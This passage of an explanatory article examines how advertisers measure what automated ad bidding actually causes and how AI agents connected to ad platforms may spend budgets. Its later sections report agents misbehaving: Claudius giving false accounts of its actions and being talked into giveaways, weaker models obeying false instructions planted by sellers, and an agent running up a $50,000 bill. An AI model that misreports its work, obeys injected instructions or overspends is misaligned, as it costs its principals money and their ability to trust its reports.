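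When more than a dozen brands that had put over 75% of their money into one kind of campaign tried an even split, the return caused by their ads fell by 18% on average. Haus did not conclude that advertisers should leave Advantage+ or that they should split their budgets evenly.

### Performance Max and the shop's own name

Google lets advertisers exclude searches for their own brands from Performance Max campaigns. Haus' *PMAX Experiments Revealed* (2024) describes tests of this option in which an advertiser divides the country into three comparable groups of regions. One group gets no Performance Max ads, one gets the campaign with brand searches included, and one gets it with them excluded.

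Excluding brand searches produced more incremental revenue in exactly half of the experiments. The gains tended to be larger than the losses, so incremental revenue rose by an average of 24% across all the tests. In every experiment that measured the cost of acquiring a new customer, that cost was 19% to 60% lower without brand searches. This fits the eBay result, since people who search for a brand by name often know it already.

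The opposite advice applies to some shops. Among brands whose average order was above $238, campaigns that included brand searches caused 27% more revenue. Haus attributes this to shops with expensive products getting fewer orders, so the bidding system needs the extra data from brand searches to learn. The mattress shop probably belongs to this group. If so, it would have to spend some of its budget on people who were coming anyway to train the system.

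The kitchenware company Caraway got one of the strongest results for keeping brand searches. It ran the test because of industry talk that Performance Max relied on people who already knew the brand, according to Haus' *Caraway Maximizes PMax via 3-Cell Incrementality Test*. The campaign with brand searches brought in 1.95 times as much total revenue as the one without, and 1.75 times as much from new customers. Google's reports overstated that campaign's effect by 33%, so about a quarter of the revenue Google credited to it was not incremental. Caraway's result and the lower cost of new customers elsewhere can both be right if the campaign spent much more when it could buy brand searches.

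Advertisers can also test Performance Max with Google's own tool. Google's *Set up Uplift experiments for Performance Max* explains that the tool splits traffic in half by default, and that Google picks the comparable campaigns unless the advertiser edits the list. The random split is a strength, but the result depends on which sales the tool counts. Suppose Performance Max ads draw 30 buyers who searched for a shop's brand and would otherwise have clicked its free link. If the tool counts only conversions credited to ads, those 30 orders appear in only one half of the test, and the shop would see an uplift of 30 orders even though its total sales had not changed. It could avoid this error by comparing total sales by region, as eBay did.

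### Why even large tests give vague answers

Randomised experiments remove bias, but their results are still subject to chance. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 field experiments by large US retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of people, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical advertiser could not tell whether it had lost half its money or made a healthy profit.

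Ads are so cheap that a tiny effect on sales pays for them, but sales vary widely from person to person. Most people buy nothing from a given shop in a given month, while a few spend hundreds of dollars. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of sales, a measure of how much they vary between people, was commonly ten times the average.

Suppose the mattress shop expands into bedding and sells an average of $5 per person in its audience, with a standard deviation of $50. Showing ads to one person costs 10 cents, and half of each sale is profit. The ads break even if they raise sales by 20 cents per person. If the shop compares n people who can see the ads with n who can't, the margin of error on the extra sales is

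1.96 × $50 × √(2 ÷ n)

With a million people in each group, the margin of error is about 14 cents. If the ads really break even, the shop would typically estimate that they added 20 cents, give or take 14, and that its return was between −69% and +69%. To narrow the range to ten points either way, it would need about 48 million people in each group and $4.8 million worth of ads.

A shop that spends $3,000 a month could reach 30,000 people at 10 cents each. Its margin of error would be about 80 cents, or 400 percentage points of return in either direction, so it would learn almost nothing about its return even from a perfect experiment.

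Lewis and Rao called an earlier version of the paper *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013). Both worked for companies that sell advertising, Lewis at Google and Rao at Microsoft, but anyone can check their arithmetic. The title is a little too strong for advertisers who spend heavily on each person. If the shop spent $1 per person instead of 10 cents, the same million-person test would measure its return to within seven points. eBay's interval was 121 points wide, but its return was so bad that it could still reach a conclusion.

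*Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) describes experiments as the recognised way to measure what ads cause, but as too noisy and too coarse to decide how much credit each ad should get. Amazon, which sells ads on its own shopping site, therefore combines experiments with statistical models. This approach makes sense, but it returns much of the calculation to the company selling the ads.

### When two ads reach different people

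The mattress shop might run a Meta A/B test to choose between two ads, one about comfort and one about back pain. It would see which ad brought more orders per viewer and perhaps use the winner on billboards and in its shop window. But even during the test, Meta's system shows each ad to the people it predicts will respond to that ad. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

The resulting mix of viewers can reverse the result. Suppose the comfort ad is better with everybody, whether or not they are about to move house:

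| | Comfort ad | Back pain ad |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from people about to move | 4% | 3.5% |
| Orders from everyone else | 1% | 0.8% |
| Share of viewers who are about to move | 20% | 60% |
| Orders from all viewers | 1.6% | 2.4% |

The back pain ad appears to perform 50% better because the system showed it to more people who needed a mattress. The shop's report includes only the bottom row.

Braun and Schwartz saw this pattern in 2018, when they helped the City of Detroit test recruitment ads on Facebook (*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, 2024). All the ads targeted the same audience, people aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence unit, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. Differences of a few points in gender wouldn't distort a result much. But gender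 was one of the few traits Facebook reported, and Braun and Schwartz worry that the system relies much more on traits the advertiser can't see.

The Detroit test had a holdout group for each ad, made up of people the system had picked to see the ad but who never saw it. This gives a sound estimate of each ad's effect on the people it reached. The two ads still can't be compared, because each estimate describes a different set of people.

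Burtch and colleagues later measured the problem across Meta's records. They compared the groups in each test on 86 traits, including 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise a person when it ranks ads. In 3,204 Lift tests, which compare people who could see the ads with people who couldn't, only 0.16% of the differences between groups were large enough to matter, compared with 22% in 181,890 A/B tests.

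They argue that Meta intends divergent delivery. An advertiser who wants to know which campaign will do better on Meta should include the system's choice of viewers in the test, because the system will keep choosing them afterward. That is right, so divergent delivery doesn't spoil a comparison between Advantage+ and a manual campaign, since finding the right people is part of what the advertiser is buying. The test must still measure the sales each campaign caused. Divergent delivery does spoil any conclusion about the ads themselves, including which one to put on a billboard.

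Burtch and colleagues found that advertisers can nearly avoid the problem using the platforms' tools, which Braun and Schwartz had thought impossible. When both halves of a test had the same goal, audience, budget, bidding and placements, the differences between viewers disappeared. Advertisers rarely set up tests this way. Only three tests in the sample qualified, though a search over two years found 17 more. Burtch and colleagues then ran their own test with matched settings, manually restricting placement to Facebook's news feed. Advantage+ requires advertisers to leave placements open, so an advertiser that wants to learn which of its ads is better has to turn off some of the automation.

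### Telling the system to count caused sales

A bidder that counts credited sales can drift toward people who were already buying, so an advertiser could try to make it count the sales its ads caused instead. TikTok did this with its own budget. Li and colleagues used experiments to train a model that estimates how many of the new users credited to each channel each day came because of the ads. On experiments the model hadn't seen, its error was 91% smaller than that of the uncorrected figures. After TikTok's marketing teams moved money in response, the share of credited users who would have come anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. TikTok had no comparison group for that change, so other causes may have contributed.

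The model needs a steady supply of experiments and is reliable only for whole channels. TikTok also divides each channel's correction among campaigns and devices, but Li and colleagues warn that these finer figures are allocations, not measurements. A manager who cut a campaign because of its individual score would be relying on an educated guess.

Meta now offers smaller advertisers a setting called Incremental Attribution, which steers a campaign toward purchases that its ads are more likely to have caused. Haus ran experiments to compare it with Meta's standard setting. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the new setting returned 0.80 times as much as the standard one. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) reports that it returned 1.26 times as much over the following year.

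Haus gives 80% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones. The second year's interval, 1.11 to 1.43, would be roughly 1.04 to 1.53 at the 95% level, so the advantage probably isn't due to chance. The first year's interval, 0.58 to 1.10, includes 1, which means no difference, so the setting may never have been worse. The mix of advertisers also changed, with brands that sell only through their own sites making up a larger share of the second year's tests. Those brands gained most, at 1.38 times the standard return, while brands that also sell through shops or marketplaces came out about even, at 1.02.

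This is the most direct evidence so far that the choice of what to count affects what the money buys. But Meta still has to estimate which purchases its own ads caused. With a budget of $3,000 a month, the mattress shop could not check that estimate with its own experiment.

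## AI agents that buy advertising

The mattress shop can't afford to test Meta's estimates, but it could use other software to monitor Meta. In 2026 the large ad platforms began letting advertisers connect AI agents to their accounts. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, including spending money, over many steps toward a goal. The shop could ask an agent in plain English to pause its worst campaigns and move the money to better ones. The agent would choose budgets and targets instead of the owner, while the platform's software would still set the bids.

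### Which agents can touch the budget

Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. The ad platform publishes a list of tools, such as one that creates a campaign or one that fetches last week's clicks, and the agent calls the ones it needs. *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026) lists official connections for Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X as of November 2026. These connections differ greatly in what they let an agent do.

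| Connection | Who runs the agent | What it can change | What limits its spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's MCP server | The advertiser, with any compatible agent | Ad materials, videos and labels | No access to campaigns, budgets, bids or keywords |
| Meta's AI connectors | The advertiser, with Claude, ChatGPT or a developer's own app | Ads, ad sets, whole campaigns and product catalogues | The permissions the advertiser approves and the budgets in the account |
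| X's MCP server | The advertiser, with Grok, Claude Code or another agent | Campaigns, budgets, targeting and posts | New campaigns start paused |
| OpenAI's Ads Manager plugin | OpenAI, inside ChatGPT or its coding agent Codex | Campaigns for ads in ChatGPT | The advertiser has to confirm each change |
| Microsoft's MCP server, at launch in June 2026 | The advertiser | Nothing | Read-only access |

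Meta gave agents the most freedom. PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that agents could create and edit whole campaigns from the first day, 29 April 2026. A Meta employee added a reminder to tell the agent about the learning phase, which typically lasts for 50 conversions and starts again after a large change. At $50 an order, the mattress shop would spend $2,500 on this phase, which is most of its monthly budget, so an agent that made a large change every week would keep restarting the phase before it finished.

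On X, an agent can't start spending just by creating a campaign. In X's suggested test, a person asks for a paused campaign with a $10 daily budget, and the agent does each step from finding the payment method to setting the targeting. Rijo (2026), in *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*, describes the pause as a human checkpoint. But the agent's tools include one that activates campaigns, so the checkpoint works only if the advertiser withholds that tool or has the agent's software ask a person before using it.

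Google's server could only read data until 2 November 2026, when Google added four tools that can change the account and turned them on by default. Each tool first does a dry run, which shows the proposed change without making it. It then uses a short code called a checksum to confirm that the final change matches the proposal, though this can't confirm that anyone read the proposal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* that Google's setup guide still described the server as strictly read-only a week later. An agency that had approved the server on that basis could have installed the new version without knowing that an agent could now alter the account.

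The platforms that sell the ads also run their own assistants, which recommend how much to buy. Meta's gives guidance and recommendations inside its campaign dashboard. Google's Performance Planner forecasts what different budgets would achieve, and since August 2026 advertisers have been able to review its suggestions and apply them to live campaigns in one step (Rijo, 2026, *Performance Planner gains one-click apply to live Google Ads campaigns*).

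Outside agents can leave a better record than automated bidders do. An agent acts through named tool calls, so whoever runs it can log every change with its time and amount. The platform's record may be less useful. An agent on X signs in with the user's credentials, so a log that lists only the user's name would not distinguish the agent's changes from the person's.

### Automated bidding for ads in ChatGPT

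OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, with no way to count conversions. By the end of August it was selling them in more than 40 countries at an annual rate of $1 billion. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* help page describes a second-price auction weighted by relevance, much like Google's. OpenAI decides where the ads appear, and its software can set the bids.

In May, ChatGPT advertisers had to set a maximum bid, and OpenAI suggested starting at $3 to $5 a click. In August, OpenAI introduced a bid strategy called Maximize results and preselected it for eligible new ad groups. OpenAI warns in *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* that the strategy doesn't guarantee any particular cost. Advertisers could switch to a maximum bid, but Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups*, found no setting that would make this the default for a whole account.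 Advertisers also had little idea what a normal price was. Clicks cost between $3 and $22, and OpenAI had published no benchmarks, according to Osmundson (2026) in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads*.

On 9 November OpenAI added target prices, which replace maximum bids in new campaigns that aim for clicks or conversions. OpenAI told advertisers in an email, reproduced in *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options* (Schwartz, 2026), that the system can bid above or below the target in any auction. Existing campaigns will lose their maximum bids on 1 January 2027. A shop that has refused to pay more than $5 a click may then pay $9 for some clicks and $2 for others.

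The daily budget has changed in the same way. It was a fixed cap for nine weeks, and then OpenAI made it an average. Under OpenAI's *Daily budgets*, a campaign with a $100 daily budget can spend $200 in a day but no more than $700 in a week. The limit is still firm and is simpler than Meta's, but OpenAI both enforces it and collects the money advertisers spend.

Advertisers on ChatGPT see impressions, clicks, spending, conversions and averages. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) says they get aggregated results and no access to individual conversations. The privacy argument for withholding detail is stronger for ChatGPT than it was for Google's search reports, because people tell ChatGPT far more than they type into a search box. But a mattress shop can't learn whether its ads appeared beside questions about back pain or bedbugs. OpenAI could report broad topics without exposing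 any conversation.

On 19 August, OpenAI began reporting purchases by people who had seen an ad without clicking, but it did not use them for bidding or billing. About two weeks later, it announced a campaign type that would bid for these purchases and charge for impressions, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* (2026). Counting every such purchase also rewards the bidding system for targeting people who were already going to buy.

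### Rival standards for agents that trade with each other

To buy space in a recipe app, the shop's agent may have to deal with an agent that works for the app's owner, and the two agents need a common format for offers and orders. Two groups are writing such a format.

Six companies, including Yahoo, PubMatic and Scope3, launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) in October 2025. They want AI agents to negotiate, plan and carry out campaigns, and each company committed $10,000 a year, according to AdExchanger's *The Ad Context Protocol Aims To Make Sense Of Agentic Ad Demand*. That is a small sum for companies of this size, though they also promised staff time.

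IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for digital advertising, prefers to extend the industry's existing standards. When it published its plans in January 2026, its chief executive, Anthony Katsur, warned against "multiple new standards that create fragmentation" (The Current). One of its standards covers agents that take part in real-time ad auctions. In September, IAB Tech Lab (2026) announced the third version of AAMP, its set of standards for advertising agents. It includes a draft format, OpenProposal, for the stage between an advertiser's brief and its commitment to buy. Rijo (2026) counts 71 fields in the format, only three of which require going back to the seller.

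AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, according to IAB Tech Lab's chief operating officer (Rijo, 2026, *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*). Buyers may therefore have to support both or choose one. Neither of the groups behind them buys ads or holds budgets, so an agent's spending limit still depends on whoever runs it.

A shared format for agents' offers could give advertisers the records they struggled to get from the open web. If the seller's agent offers space at $5.00 per thousand impressions and the invoice comes to $5.50, the advertiser can compare the invoice with the saved offer without any right to audit the seller. But the offer contains only the agreed price, so the advertiser can't use it to check whether the ads ran or who saw them.

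### No well-sourced loss of an ad budget yet

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no well-sourced public case of an AI agent misspending an advertising budget. This is only mild evidence that agents are safe, because most platforms have let agents change campaigns for only a few months, and an agency that lost a client's money would have little reason to publicise it.

Some advertisers said Meta had permanently restricted or banned their accounts after they connected Claude Code, but nobody has confirmed a link, according to Digiday's *Meta opens its ad ecosystem to third party AI tools*. Newman (2026) describes problems from the builder's side in *Building an AI agent for ad management*, including confident mistakes and the delay before conversions appear. If a shop spends $500 on Monday and its customers take a week to decide, an agent that reads the dashboard on Tuesday will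 find no orders and may pause a campaign that was working.

The closest documented case comes from accounting. A financial company gave an agent access to its billing databases to reconcile its ledger. The agent hit a corrupted record, kept retrying, and made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. The agent spent more than $800 a minute, so a daily spending report would have come too late, but a fixed limit on the number of calls would have stopped it.

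### Agents that ran a shop and agents that went shopping

Experiments give a better idea of how language models handle money, but most published experiments used models from 2025, which are much weaker than current models.

Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to below $800. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced it would end the discount codes, but it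 was offering them again within days.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models and better tools mostly ended the weeks of negative margins. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to keep Claudius in check. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. A rule that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer helped more. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who had a similar machine in their newsroom, persuaded it to give things away, partly by using forged board documents, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

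In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers had 100 AI customer agents look for restaurants and builders among 300 business agents in a simulated market. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool gave them the right businesses to choose from. But all the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' gains fell from about 2,000 to 1,400 with GPT-5 and from 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4. Some weaker models sent all their payments to businesses that had planted false instructions in their messages, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them.

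If current agents still favour the first offer, a seller of ad space could win an advertiser's money by answering faster, much as made-for-advertising sites won it by showing viewable ads. An advertiser could prevent this fairly easily by making the agent wait for several offers before choosing.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real goods on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. In parallel runs, people whose agent used a stronger model got better deals, and those with the weaker model didn't notice that they had done worse. A small advertiser with a cheaper, weaker agent would see a list of completed purchases at reasonable prices, but the list wouldn't show what a better agent could have got.

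### What carries over from automated bidding

AI agents and automated bidders both optimize for whatever the advertiser measures. An agent told to lower the cost per booking will find that fake bookings are the cheapest, just as the bidder did. The agent can do more damage, because it can move money between campaigns and perhaps even change which action counts as a conversion. It could also do less, because unlike the bidder it can phone or email the people on the booking list and discover that they don't exist.

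An agent that reads a platform's reports sees the same totals as the advertiser, not the underlying records. It may analyse the totals better, but it can't recover a search term that Google has left out.

The use of defaults has carried over almost unchanged from earlier automated bidding systems. Google switched on write access for agents without updating its guide, and OpenAI preselected automated bidding, so advertisers had to discover each default before they could refuse it.

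In 2023 Meta's cost caps failed along with the bidder that was supposed to obey them. An agent told to stay under $1,000 can have the same weakness, because the instruction is only text that the model usually follows. In *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, Brinsa (2026) quotes WPP Media executive Elizabeth Harden's view that people should be involved in every task, and asks whether the software enforces this.

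Limits on each campaign don't solve the problem either, because an agent may be able to create more campaigns. Ten ChatGPT campaigns with $100 daily budgets could each spend twice that on the first day, or $2,000 in total, without breaking any rule. The shop needs a limit on the whole account, or on the card that pays for it, that the agent has no tool to change. Advertisers can arrange this more easily for an agent than for a bidder, because they choose what the agent can access.

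Whether the company selling the ads also provides the buyer's agent depends on the product. With OpenAI's plugin, one company sells the ad, sets the bid and recommends the budget. X and Grok also have the same owner. Anthropic, however, earns nothing from Meta's ads when Claude manages them. When an advertiser asked whether Claude could switch off Meta's automated enhancements, a Meta employee said it should be able to, but advised testing the enhancements first. An agent whose maker doesn't sell the ads can check every new campaign and undo defaults that a tired person would miss.

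### When it pays to mislead your own bidder

Advertisers might also be tempted to deceive their own agents. Kolumbus and Nisan studied this in two papers, *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) and *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021). In their model, each person tells a software agent what an item is worth, and the agents bid against each other in thousands of auctions. Each agent learns to favor the bids that would have earned its user the most so far.

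Kolumbus and Nisan found that when learning agents do the bidding, second-price auctions no longer reward users for truthfully reporting how much they value an item. In one of their examples, the item is worth 1 to one user and 0.5 to the other, and a user can gain by exaggerating its value to the agent.

The reason is that a losing agent learns very little. Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to the mattress shop and $1.00 to its rival, and both tell their agents the truth. The rival's agent soon wins every time. The shop's agent earns nothing whether it bids 10 cents or 50, so it has no reason to prefer either, and its bids stay scattered. If they are spread evenly between zero and 60 cents, the rival pays an average of 30 cents a click. (The even spread is a simplification.)

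Now the shop tells its agent that a click is worth $1.50, when it is really worth 60 cents. Its agent wins every time, and the rival's bids scatter between zero and $1.00. The shop pays an average of 50 cents a click, so it gains 10 cents a click by misleading its agent. The rival can do the same, and Kolumbus and Nisan treat the choice of what to report as a second game between the users.

In a first-price auction the lie loses the shop money, because its agent has to bid and pay about $1.00 to beat the rival for a click worth 60 cents. Kolumbus and Nisan find that users of learning agents do best by telling the truth in first-price auctions, which is the opposite of the usual advice to people who bid for themselves.

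The result doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT or Google, although both run something like a second-price auction, because their bidders work toward targets and budgets, which the agents in the papers don't have. But advertisers do give their bidders false information. The shops that set Meta's daily budget at 10 or 20 times what they meant to spend did this, and it worked well until the cap failed.

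Misleading a language-model agent is riskier than misleading an automated bidder, which uses a false value only to set bids. An agent might also use it to pick suppliers, approve a higher fee or decide that an expensive campaign is going well. The lie might also fail, since people's instructions to their agents had no clear effect on prices in *Project Deal*. An agent that negotiates with a seller in words could also reveal the false value, which might lead the seller to ask for a higher price.

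### How far the comparison holds

In some ways, agents are more dangerous than automated bidders. A bidder can waste a budget inside one company's auctions, but an agent can also sign up for software, write misleading ads or agree to a contract. The accounting agent's bill came from calls to other software, so a limit on payments from the ledger would not have prevented it.

An agent also explains its actions, and its explanations can be wrong. Claudius wrote that the discounts would end, but they didn't. During the same trial it claimed that it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer, and later described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that had never taken place. An automated bidder gives no reasons that an advertiser could mistake for evidence. An owner who reads "I moved $400 to Search because it converts better" may well not check whether the $400 moved or whether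 Search converts better. The owner can check the transfer in the saved tool calls, but finding out whether Search converts better requires an experiment.

Automated bidding is arguably a poor guide to how AI agents will buy advertising. Advertisers' trouble with bidders came mostly from dealing with a few sellers who wrote the software, ran the auction and kept the records. A buyer can choose its own agent, replace it and read its log. The agent might also do checks that small advertisers never had time for, such as searching a file of individual clicks for the twelve that came from one parked domain. Agents also fail differently. Claudius lost money because people talked it into discounts, and Google's bidder can't be persuaded that way. On this view, advertisers have little to learn from the history of Performance Max and should worry more about fraudsters who write to their agents.

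The argument for comparing AI agents to automated bidding systems is that the companies that sell ads are building assistants too, and can decide what outside agents may see and do. OpenAI moved from maximum bids to averages in less than a year, with the same preselected settings and the same kind of totals that advertisers had complained about elsewhere. Buyers seem to expect more of this. MediaPost's *Advertisers Love AI Until It Reaches For The Budget* (2026) reports that marketers happily let AI analyse their campaigns but are much less comfortable letting it control budgets or bids unsupervised.

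The comparison with automated bidding seems strong for an agent that the seller supplies and fairly weak for one that the buyer runs. A shop that uses OpenAI's plugin to buy ChatGPT ads is in much the same position as a Performance Max customer, except that the system also answers its questions. If the shop connects Claude to its Meta account, the agent does not serve Meta's interests, but the shop still depends on Meta's bidder and figures. It then has two systems to check and can keep a full record only of the agent's work.
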